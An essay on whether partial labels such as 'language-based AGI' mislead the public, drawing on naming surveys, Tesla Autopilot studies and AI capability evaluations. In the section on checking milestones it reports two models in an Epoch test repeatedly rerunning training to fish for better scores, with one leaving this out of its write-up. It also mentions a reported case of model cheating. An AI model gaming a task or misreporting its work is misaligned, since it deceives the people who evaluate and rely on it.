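Many people don't know what "AGI" stands for. In his early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd puts the share who know at 70% among people at the biggest AI conference and 10% among the public.

The conference figure appears to come from Leo Gao, who also wrote the 2020 essay on text prediction. In *My hobby*, written under the name nablatheta, Gao describes asking 38 people at NeurIPS 2024 what AGI stands for. Only 63% knew. Others guessed "artificial generative intelligence" or "Amazon general intelligence". Even a random sample of 38 people would leave a margin of error from about 47% to 77%, and Gao stopped passers-by rather than sampling randomly. Gao repeated the exercise a year later with 115 people. The 10% figure for the public is harder to trace. Gao's informal questioning of people on the street suggested that the true number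 "would round down to 0%".

In a better survey, about a related abbreviation, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what "LLM" stands for. Of those asked, 34% got it right and 48% weren't sure. Even among people who use AI every day, only 41% knew.

Someone who can expand "AGI" correctly may still picture a conscious robot. Polls about AGI usually describe it, so they measure reactions to the description and not to the term. Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, surveyed nearly 500 American adults in 2021 and a similar number in 2023 about a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can. Agreement that such a system was possible rose between the two surveys. Gao paid a polling company to ask a similar question in mid-2025 and found that 25% of Americans thought AGI would ever be possible. About half a year later, 35% did.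 Gao's polls were small, with 200 to 500 respondents each according to the LessWrong discussion of *My hobby*, and Gao couldn't name the company.

The two sets of polls can't be combined, because Jones and Skiena used "AGI" for a machine that equals people and Gao used it for one that surpasses them. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who use the term now mean superintelligence, or something with a soul or consciousness. Rehak (2021), in *The Language Labyrinth*, a scholarly critique of AI terminology, likewise defines AGI as including consciousness, intentions "and maybe even emotions", none of which appears in OpenAI's charter or in Hinton's definition. By that standard, no test score could show that a system was AGI, with or without a qualifier such as "language-based".

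People who don't know the term "AGI" may rely on their existing idea of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. "Language-based" adds little for someone who already pictures a chatbot, but it greatly changes the picture for someone who imagines the Terminator, because it removes the body.

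*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) suggests that a similar confusion may affect surveys about AI in general. People who object to "AI" making decisions may be imagining an autonomous general intelligence when the system is an ordinary statistical model. The paper offers this as a caution about interpreting its results and did not measure it. It recommends giving different respondents different definitions to see how much the answers change.

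Much of the public doesn't recognize the abbreviation "AGI". These people are unlikely to overlook the qualifier in "language-based AGI", because it is the only part they understand. This reasoning doesn't apply to labels made of ordinary words, such as "medical superintelligence", or to "artificial general intelligence" written out in full.

### Experiments with other names

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether a system's name affects what people think of it. In their first experiment, 397 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no description of the system. They rated how complex, familiar, controllable, humanlike and capable it seemed, and whether they could picture it.

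The name affected every rating. People thought "artificial intelligence" sounded more humanlike than most of the alternatives, and more capable than an "algorithm", "machine learning" or an "automated system". But they also rated "computer" and "computer program" highly for capability, so a grander term didn't always make a system seem more capable. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 18% in how capable it seemed.

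The participants then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, including forecasting the weather, reading X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. The name made no detectable difference. On a five-point scale, ratings for each term were within 0.14 points of those for "artificial intelligence". Average ratings for different tasks were up to 1.8 points apart, and people thought machines were good at forecasting the weather and bad at diagnosing mental illness. With about 40 people per term, the experiment could have missed a difference of about a quarter of a point. Langer and colleagues also suspect that asking for a comparison with humans led people to treat every term as "not a human".

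In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which a manager or a system either assigned a worker named Chris a machine part to check or evaluated his calls with customers. The stories otherwise differed only in the name of the decision-maker. People trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". The effect also depended on the task. Among the systems, the "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning him work.

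Together, the experiments suggest that a name can make a system sound cleverer without making people trust it more. That complicates the usual worry about "AGI", that an impressive name will lead people to rely on a system too much. The experiments also suggest that a name has less influence when people consider a specific task, because they already have opinions about the task. But Langer and colleagues ran these experiments before ChatGPT existed, and they compared whole terms. They didn't test the effect of adding a qualifier to a term, as partial AGI labels do.

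### What drivers thought "Autopilot" meant

Researchers know more about the names of driver-assistance systems, because misunderstanding such a system can kill someone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by car insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five systems on the market. All five could steer within a lane and control speed, but needed the driver to pay attention. The drivers saw the systems' names but not the brands, and each answered questions about two names, so roughly 800 people judged each one.

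According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's system, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any of the other names. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

InsideEVs' *IIHS*, an article about the survey, puts Cadillac's "Super Cruise" at the other end, with 27%, although it was the only system designed to let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods. The name "Super Cruise" therefore led most people to expect too little of the system, the opposite of the effect "Autopilot" had.

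Three years later, the institute surveyed about 600 regular users of such systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports how many were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

| System | Thought hands-off driving was safe, from the name alone (2019) | Regular users comfortable treating the car as self-driving (2022) |
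|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 12% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 53% |

The questions differ, so the percentages in the two columns aren't comparable, but Super Cruise's rank went from last to first. Its users had felt the car steer itself, and they had probably seen commercials in which drivers clapped along to a song. They were also mostly men over 50, while Autopilot owners were younger. A name seems to matter most to people who know nothing else about a system, and experience and advertising can later outweigh it.

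Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist" is the closest of the three to a partial AGI label, because it adds a modest word to an ambitious one. Its users were by far the least likely to treat the car as self-driving. The word "Assist" may have contributed, but so may the system's design, which required hands on the wheel and let drivers steer without switching it off. Isolating the word's effect would require comparing the names "ProPILOT" and "ProPILOT Assist" for the same car.

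### The California case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) went further and treated two of Tesla's names as false advertising. It filed accusations in November 2023 over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and an administrative judge heard the case in July 2025. That December, California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the decision that both terms were misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars. The DMV did not suspend the manufacturing license, and it gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before it would suspend the sales license.

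On February 17, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had complied by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and would keep both licenses. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV decided that this one qualifier was enough to fix a name it had found misleading. That precedent gives some support to the view that "language-based" can do the same for "AGI". However, the new name still contradicts itself if taken literally, since a car that needs supervision isn't fully self-driving, and neither announcement includes evidence that drivers understand it better than the old one.

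Tesla is also suing to overturn the decision. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues in its complaint, dated February 13, that the DMV never proved that the names had misled consumers. ArcaMax adds that Tesla wants to regain the right to use both names. Tesla has a point about the evidence. The 2019 survey tested the names in isolation, whereas a buyer also gets a manual, and Tesla's manual described the steering as a "hands-on feature". But 42% of regular Autopilot users were comfortable treating the car as self-driving in 2022, so the manual and the warnings had not corrected everybody. The case also covered Tesla's website, which had promised trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", a claim that would be misleading under any name.

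### Where the comparison with cars fails

The 48% figure summarizes how far "Autopilot" misleads people, but no single percentage could do the same for "emerging AGI". The survey covered one activity, driving, and had a right answer for each system, because a driver is either allowed to let go of the wheel or not. A language model can attempt thousands of tasks, and it may succeed at a given one on some days and fail on others. Someone can overestimate its arithmetic on long documents while underestimating its programming.

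Most people who come across a term like "Emerging AGI" find it in a speech, a headline or a research paper, whereas "Autopilot" was the name of a product that its owners used every day. Chatbot users can check a grand claim against their own experience, at least on the subjects they ask about. But in a Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults said they don't use chatbots, so they have to rely on other people's descriptions.

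Drivers knew the word "autopilot" from airplanes and applied their idea of what it does to cars. That idea was wrong even for airplanes, where pilots stay on duty. People have no such idea to apply when they hear the letters "AGI". "Medical superintelligence" is much more like "Autopilot" than "language-based AGI" is, because "medical" and "super" are familiar words that people already have ideas about.

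The last difference is who gets hurt. A driver who trusts Autopilot too much risks a crash. Investors and officials are the most exposed to talk of AGI, and they are better placed than a driver to ask for evidence before trusting a system. But if they misjudge it, much of the harm may fall on other people.

### Do people drop the qualifier?

Those who think partial labels overstate what AI can do usually worry that the labels lose their definitions as people repeat them. For example, a researcher writes "emerging AGI" in a paper that defines the term. A journalist or executive repeats it without the definition, somebody shortens it to "AGI", and the public concludes that machines now match people. According to Rehak, technical terms in general do no harm among specialists, but when they spread, each "easily loses its context, its specificity and its limitations."

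Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, object to the term itself, with or without a qualifier. They argue that it has no precise meaning and that its purpose is to evoke "something with awesome power", as "AI" did before marketers overused it. They think anyone who takes the term seriously will believe that a program good at predicting words can also close gaps in social services or do science by itself. Their examples involve powerful people. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, suggested not worrying about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also say the promise of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had just passed. Marcus made a narrower version of this complaint about Huang's post.

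This argument is strongest for officials and investors, who know the term and can act on it. The "Autopilot" survey gives it some support by showing that a name alone can raise expectations by at least 15 percentage points. The qualifier also does get lost. Huang himself, not a journalist, dropped "for many tasks" within eleven days.

But hardly any of Hanna and Bender's evidence is about partial labels. Schmidt was talking about AGI without a qualifier, and California's governor was talking about "AI" when he suggested that technology could help solve traffic and homelessness. These cases show that people expect too much of AI, but not that "language-based AGI" would have made them expect more than "AI" did. It might have made them expect less. The experiment by Langer and colleagues adds to the doubt, because the more impressive name led to less trust.

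Their description of the technology is also out of date. Calling a language model proficient at one thing was already debatable in June 2025, and the new mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 make it hard to dismiss AI doing science as hype. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) goes further than Hanna and Bender and puts large language models in the same "domain-specific" category as Go programs and translation software. Someone who believed that would be very surprised by a model that can also write software and read a contract. A label that understates a system's abilities can mislead people as much as one that overstates them, so critics of hype should be held to the same standard as companies.

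### Do partial labels reveal progress?

Mollick and Legg have a reason to accept some confusion. If "AGI" is the only term available, every system that falls short is just "not AGI", which doesn't show how much the systems have improved. Even Todd, who thinks AGI doesn't exist yet, accepts that calling Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI "helps highlight that it's far more general than past AI systems."

A label shows progress only if it changes as systems improve, and most partial labels do not. *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-5 more than twice as high as GPT-4, yet "emerging" and "jagged" fit both. Somebody who followed the news only through these labels would not have learned that systems improved in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Legg's terms, "minimal" and "full", are slightly better because a system could at least move from one to the other.

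Supporters could reply that a label can be useful without ranking systems. It may only need to correct people whose views are badly out of date, such as a school principal who tried a chatbot in 2022 and still thinks of it as a toy. Langer and colleagues give this reply some support, since they found that the name affected how capable a system seemed. But the principal would be no better informed if the label led them to believe that a chatbot can do anything.

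How much a qualifier helps probably depends on how much else people know. Two researchers who have both read the "Levels of AGI" paper can use "emerging" as shorthand for a page of explanation. But qualifiers don't always help, even among specialists. "Sparks" of AGI was a heavily qualified claim, and Aguilera Briones points out that people largely agreed on what GPT-4 did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

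Most other people would need the label explained, and a short explanation may help only partly. In a second study, the IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of a car's dashboard and gave half the volunteers a brief introduction to its icons. The introduction helped them notice when the lane-centering system had switched itself off, but often they still couldn't explain why. A sentence explaining "jagged" might likewise teach people that a model has gaps without helping them guess where.

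### Can a label make AGI sound tame?

Todd's worry is the opposite of Hanna and Bender's. Todd calls insisting that AGI already exists "rhetorically deflationary," because people who hear that AGI has arrived, but see little change around them, conclude that it was never a big deal and that those who warned about it were exaggerating. Todd wants to keep the term for a system that can do almost everything a person can, because such a system might cause explosive economic growth or take control away from people. If the public has already dismissed "AGI" as unimportant, it may dismiss warnings about that system too.

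The argument is plausible. Even a listener who knows what current systems like Astra can do could draw a false conclusion about what comes next. The argument applies most directly to unqualified claims like Huang's. A partial label could reduce the problem or make it worse. "Minimal AGI" implies that something fuller is still to come, which leaves room for Todd's warning. Forrester's phrase, "AGI, but just barely competent", may leave people remembering mainly that AGI turned out to be unimpressive.

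The public has shown little sign so far of becoming less worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, less than four weeks after Brockman and Huang announced the AGI era, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In an earlier poll of Gao's, 75% of Americans called building superintelligent AI a bad idea and 6% called it a good one. Neither poll tests Todd's argument, because nobody knows what the figures would have been without the announcements. Many respondents may never have heard them, and some may not have known the term AGI.

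A second version of the argument is that the qualifier can make a dangerous system sound harmless by describing what it lacks. A legislator who hears that a model is "only" language-based, or that it scores zero for long-term memory, may naturally conclude that rules can wait. But a swindler can use that model to write a thousand convincing letters even if it won't remember them the next day. Gaps can also add to the danger when a system is capable enough to be put in charge. In March 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot switched on drove under the side of a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver.

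The public doesn't seem to make the mistake of thinking that AI in general needs a body to do damage. When Gao asked Americans about AI risks, the most common worries were misinformation and deepfakes (70%) and fraud and cybercrime (66%), none of which requires a body. Loss of control worried 57%, about the same as lost jobs and lower wages. It is unknown whether hearing "language-based" would change people's views, and legislators, who have more reason to look for an excuse to wait, may react differently from the people in Gao's polls.

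### An experiment that would settle it

The three arguments lead to different predictions, so one experiment could test them against each other. Researchers would choose a real system and measure how often it succeeds at each of, say, forty tasks, including written tasks, tasks that involve images or remembering earlier sessions, and a few physical ones. They would then randomly divide volunteers into groups and describe the system to each group differently: as an "AI model", as "AGI", as "language-based AGI", or through a capability profile that scores each ability separately. The volunteers would estimate the system's chance of success at each task and earn a bonus for accuracy.

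Measuring each group's error would take two numbers. The average of prediction minus outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, shows whether people expect too much or too little. The average *squared* difference shows how far off they are in either direction. Suppose the system always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest, and a volunteer answers 50% every time. The first number is zero, even though the answers don't distinguish the tasks the system can do from those it can't. The second is 0.25, so it matters more for a jagged system, which does well at some tasks and badly at others.

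Whether people drop the qualifier could be measured directly, using the physical tasks:

R = (A − Q) / (A − B)

A is the average prediction from people who saw "AGI", Q is the average from those who saw "language-based AGI", and B is the average from those who saw "AI model". If A is higher than B, R = (A − Q)/(A − B) is the share of the extra expectation that the qualifier removes. In an invented example where the task is folding laundry and A, Q and B are 50%, 45% and 20%, R is 5/30, or 17%, and Hanna and Bender would be mostly right. If R were close to 100%, people would be taking the qualifier into account, and the case against "language-based" would be much weaker.

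The groups would have to be larger than those in Langer and colleagues' experiments, which had about 40 people for each of ten terms. If predictions typically differed from the average by 30 percentage points, detecting a five-point difference between two groups would take about 560 people in each. Four groups would need around 2,200 people, roughly the size of the "Autopilot" survey. Researchers should also run the experiment separately with people who buy software for hospitals and with legislators' staff, since an average over the general public could hide effects on the audiences that matter most.

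The experiment could also test Rehak's account of how terms spread. Each volunteer would describe the system from memory to another person, who would then make the predictions. Volunteers who noticed a qualifier when reading may still leave it out when they describe the system. To test Todd's argument, researchers could give all the volunteers the same description of the system but tell only half of them that experts consider it AGI. All the volunteers would then answer questions about future AI and whether governments should prepare for it. If Todd is right, the people who had heard that AGI was already here would be less concerned.

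A profile contains more information than a label and takes longer to read, which gives it an unfair advantage in the comparison. Another group should see "language-based AGI" with one sentence of explanation, and some volunteers should get only ten seconds to read whatever they are shown, about as long as most people spend on a headline. If the profile helped only those who had time to study it, it would be useful to a hospital's purchasing department but would do little for people who read the news on their phones.

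## What could be said instead?

Anyone who stops using the phrase "language-based AGI" still has to describe what the model can do. Critics of the term have suggested dropping AGI as a goal, adopting a new term, naming milestones after the work a system could take over, and agreeing on a list of tasks before anyone claims success. These suggestions differ greatly in how much a buyer or a legislator would learn from them.

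### Dropping AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of the whole field. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is that people who share the word assume they share an aim. Another is that the vague aim encourages bad science, because researchers who never said what would count as failure can present almost any result as progress. Definitions of AGI also contain value judgments that look like technical choices, such as how much paid work matters. Money and luck help decide which goals win, and claims that AI can replace experts spread through the media without anybody asking the experts.

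The remaining trap, "generality debt", matters most for partial labels. Developers take on this debt when they rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what the tool is for. If a model can supposedly do anything, nobody has to specify what it must do well, and engineers can't test it under normal operating conditions because it has none. The label "language-based AGI" does very little to fix this, because it excludes physical work but doesn't name any task that the model has to do.

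Blili-Hamelin's group recommends setting more specific goals, pursuing many instead of one, and letting more communities and disciplines help choose them. They also consider whether the field could keep AGI and define it better. They credit the "Levels of AGI" paper with avoiding some of the traps, and admit they can't rule out better attempts. But they argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that even with a careful definition, the term's associations let interested parties attach utopias or catastrophes to it when they want more money or power.

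This is a convincing case against organizing a research field around AGI, but it is less useful to someone describing a finished model. Even if a lab abandoned AGI as a goal, a hospital would still need to know how wide a range of work the lab's model can handle. The advice to be specific also applies to describing a model, but someone still has to write the description.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

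In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, proposed superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a replacement term in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They define SAI as AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It could also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

One argument for dropping the word "general" is that it doesn't describe anyone, people included. Evolution made humans good at what kept their ancestors alive, and people mistake this collection of skills for generality because they can't see their own blind spots. On this view, even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because it is no longer very difficult to write a program that plays far better.

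They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, as mathematical support. Roughly, it states that no method of learning beats any other when you average over every possible problem. Suppose a lamp has flashed red three times and you have to guess whether the fourth flash will be red or green. If every sequence is equally likely, betting that the pattern will continue wins exactly as often as betting against it. A method can beat chance only if the problems have some regularity and the method suits it.

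Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an AI for everything isn't feasible and that specialized systems will outperform general ones. They argue that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks could devote almost no energy to each. But the theorem counts every conceivable problem equally, including patternless ones that nobody will ever need to solve. The energy argument also works only if tasks have little in common, and many overlap, as accounting and physics do in using arithmetic. They concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they conflict. Whether specialists do better in a given field therefore has to be tested. AlphaFold supports their conclusion, but GPT-5.5 did as well on emergency cases without Microsoft's medical system as with it, and Claude, a general-purpose model, helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis.

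Yampolskiy (2020) had already argued in *Human ≠ AGI* that people aren't general. He imagines a company that unveils an AI which can't multiply 317 by 913. When a customer complains, the company replies that the AI is human-level, and most people can't do that either. Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so people aren't general if there is even one task that another agent could learn and no human could. He takes an example of such a task from LeCun. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon scrambled their order at birth, the brain would still receive the same information, but LeCun is sure the child would never see as well as other people. A program that made no assumptions about which fibers were neighbors wouldn't be affected.

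Goldfeder's group then gives up on generality, while Yampolskiy keeps "AGI" for a system that can learn everything learnable, which makes AGI the same as superintelligence. He thinks such a system could escape the No Free Lunch theorem by choosing among many algorithms. That doesn't work, because a procedure for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm and would choose no better than chance on patternless problems.

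Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite amounts of all three. Both sides have a point, but the dispute matters little for partial labels. People who hear "AGI" want to know whether the system can do what people do, not whether it could still see if its nerves were scrambled. That is a reasonable question even if people aren't general.

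SAI also doesn't describe any current system, because it requires the ability to learn to beat people at *every* task they can do, and no current model comes close on physical work. A company that wanted to credit its model with part of this ability would have to call it "language-based SAI" or "emerging SAI", which are partial labels with the same problem as "language-based AGI".

### Is adaptation easier to measure?

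Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition in OpenAI's charter partly because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills, but a tester would still have to decide which skills to test. A list of "any task humans can do" would be at least as long as OpenAI's, and tasks beyond human ability count only if they have "utility", which the paper deliberately leaves undefined.

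Measuring speed on one task is more manageable. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports on a test in which models play a board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. This is worth testing because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and few exams would have revealed that.

Even here, the result depends on what the tester counts. Suppose one model improves from 20 points to 60 over ten games and another improves from 70 to 80. A test of improvement would favor the first, which gained four times as many points, but a test of how soon each reaches 60 would favor the second, which started above 60. Testers also have to choose whether to measure speed in games, hours or dollars. Adaptation is worth measuring, but it isn't clearly easier to measure than performance.

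### Naming the work

Another option is to name what a system could take over. Todd recommends this and collects several examples. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of such milestones in its model of AI progress. Holden Karnofsky proposed "transformative AI", and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote about a "drop-in remote worker".

| Milestone | What the system could do | What would confirm it |
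|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the coding at a leading AI company | The company no longer needs software engineers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research and development | Research continues at full speed without human researchers |
| Drop-in remote worker | Almost any job that a person can do remotely | Employers hire it for whole jobs and don't have to redesign them |
| Transformative AI | Change society as much as the industrial revolution did | Years of economic and social data |

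The first three are much more informative than "language-based AGI" because they name the work and the people whose jobs are at stake. "Transformative AI" doesn't specify what the system can do. It usefully covers a system that is brilliant at science and useless at everything else, which could change the world without being general. But nobody could tell at launch whether a model deserved the name.

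A functional milestone can sound more exact than it is. The AI Futures Project also defines a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over a company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median one. If the median researcher scored 50 on a scale of research ability and the best scored 80, the AI would need to score 140, but no such scale exists.

"Drop-in remote worker" is close to what "language-based AGI" seems to mean, and it is a harder standard to meet than an exam because an employee has to find out what the job requires. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded it by the standards they apply to people. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A worker who met two-thirds of the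 requirements would be useful, but the employer would still need someone to do the rest.

Companies already use functional thresholds when they assess danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the GPT-5.6 family "High" for capability in cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement. These three ratings are more useful to a legislator than the label "emerging AGI", because each one points to a different kind of rule. But OpenAI sets the thresholds and assigns the ratings itself, so an outsider would want to see the tests.

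### How to check a milestone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test Epoch AI ran to find out how close AI is to automating AI research. Models had to rediscover SDPO, a training method that humans had recently invented and the models had never seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, no internet access, and instructions to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

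Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 couldn't match SDPO either, though they had probably seen the paper in training.

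Claims about milestones should be this specific. Epoch fixed the task, the budget and the human result to beat, so a critic can dispute any of them. The human result is the most questionable, because a published method is a success selected from many attempts. Plenty of human researchers might also have failed to find a method as good with 3,000 hours of computing. Asking human teams to try the same task without seeing the paper would show how many fail.

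A model that passed would also have matched only one piece of research. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are the group's own estimates, but a list like this makes it harder to mistake progress on one task for progress on all. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evaluations cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, and that much of research doesn't consist of such tasks.

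A model can also help researchers a great deal long before it replaces them. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. So the same model that failed to invent a training method made people about 1.8 times as fast at some research work as the older model did. "AGI for research" would hide the difference between these abilities, which "speeds up researchers" and "replaces researchers" make clear.

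### Ten tasks and a bet

Fixing the tasks in advance prevents both sides from changing the criteria later. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

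Ordinary adults can do four of the ten tasks: follow a new film, understand a new novel, write an accurate short biography and learn a new video game. Two need an expert: writing legal briefs without invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, making a Nobel-caliber discovery and converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

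A system that could do everything on this list that ordinary adults and experts can do would score only six. To pass, it would also need to do two of the four hardest tasks. Hardly any human could do that, which supports Forrester's complaint about the bet. But a system could pass while failing any two tasks, such as following a film and learning a game, and someone told only that it scored "eight out of ten" wouldn't know which two it had failed.

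The rules address several problems that a label doesn't. Ten separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt one system to each task at a reasonable cost. Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges decides, and may consider how general the winning system is. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in robot hardware. Success on eight of the ten tasks would therefore support a claim about what AI can do at a screen, but wouldn't test its physical abilities.

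On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that Marcus credited Astra with one or two, but only the judges' decision will count. The proof-conversion task looks closest to being met, since AGI Society notes that OpenAI used Astra to formalize its Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

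### Rewriting one sentence

A capability profile can combine the best parts of these proposals. Take the sentence "This model is language-based AGI." For an invented model with invented results, a more useful version might be:

> Working alone with a web browser and a code editor, the model attempted 300 written tasks from 20 office jobs. Experienced professionals rated its work on 62% of them at least as good as a colleague's. It succeeded at nine in ten tasks that take a person under half an hour, but at only half of those that take a day. Nobody has tested it on live conversation, video or physical work.

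From this, an employer can learn which jobs the testers sampled, whom the model was compared with, how often it fails and how much it did unaided. It also separates what nobody has tested from what the model can't do, a distinction "language-based" obscures. And people can prove it wrong. If a second group of professionals preferred the model's work on only 30% of the tasks, the company would have to explain the discrepancy, whereas almost no result would disprove "language-based AGI".

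A note under the passage should give the test conditions, including the model version, the harness, the number of attempts, the cost and how the graders treated cheating. It also needs a date, because Kinniment and colleagues find that models' research abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The note should also identify who controlled publication. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, its agreement with OpenAI required the company's communications and legal team to review and approve the post. The post still reported the model's cheating, but readers are entitled to know about the arrangement.

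The invented passage is about 70 words long, which is too long for a headline. A shorter version, "matches experienced office workers on six written tasks in ten", would fit and is still far more informative than the label. A company could cheat here too, by choosing the 20 jobs its model does best, so an outside group should choose the tasks before the results are known, as Marcus and Brundage did.

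### The case for keeping "AGI"

People keep using "AGI" whatever its critics recommend, and none of the alternatives is as short. Todd observes that almost all search traffic is for "AI" and "AGI", while "transformative AI" hasn't caught on. Many people can't say what "AGI" stands for, so it is well known mainly among those who follow the subject. For everyone else, Helen Toner's suggestion, "human-level AI", would be easier to understand and more openly vague.

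Todd's better argument is that the term marks a real threshold. AI that can do less than people remains a tool, and tools make workers more productive. Electricity, computers and the internet all did this while economic growth stayed at about 2% a year. AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like a huge increase in the number of workers. If it could also do research, Todd thinks it might fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. A word for that threshold is useful, even if nobody can say exactly where the threshold is.

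Andrew Conner doubts that there is a single point at which AI becomes AGI. In correspondence that Milan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Conner imagines people in the 19th century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines soon dug holes far better than people, later washed dishes about as well, and still struggle to sew clothes. Conner argues that it is meaningless to ask when machines overtook humans at mechanical work, though it would mean something to say that AI is better than nearly all people at nearly all tasks. The comparison describes progress so far well, but digging machines never designed better versions of themselves. If AI takes over AI research, progress could speed up in a way that mechanization never did.

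Todd's threshold is a reason to keep "AGI" for systems that have crossed it. It gives much less support to "language-based AGI", which applies the term to a system that may fall well short. An important exception is that a system with no physical skills might be able to automate AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. Todd expects this could happen before AI can do most other jobs, and in early 2026 put the chance of it happening before 2029 at about 25%.
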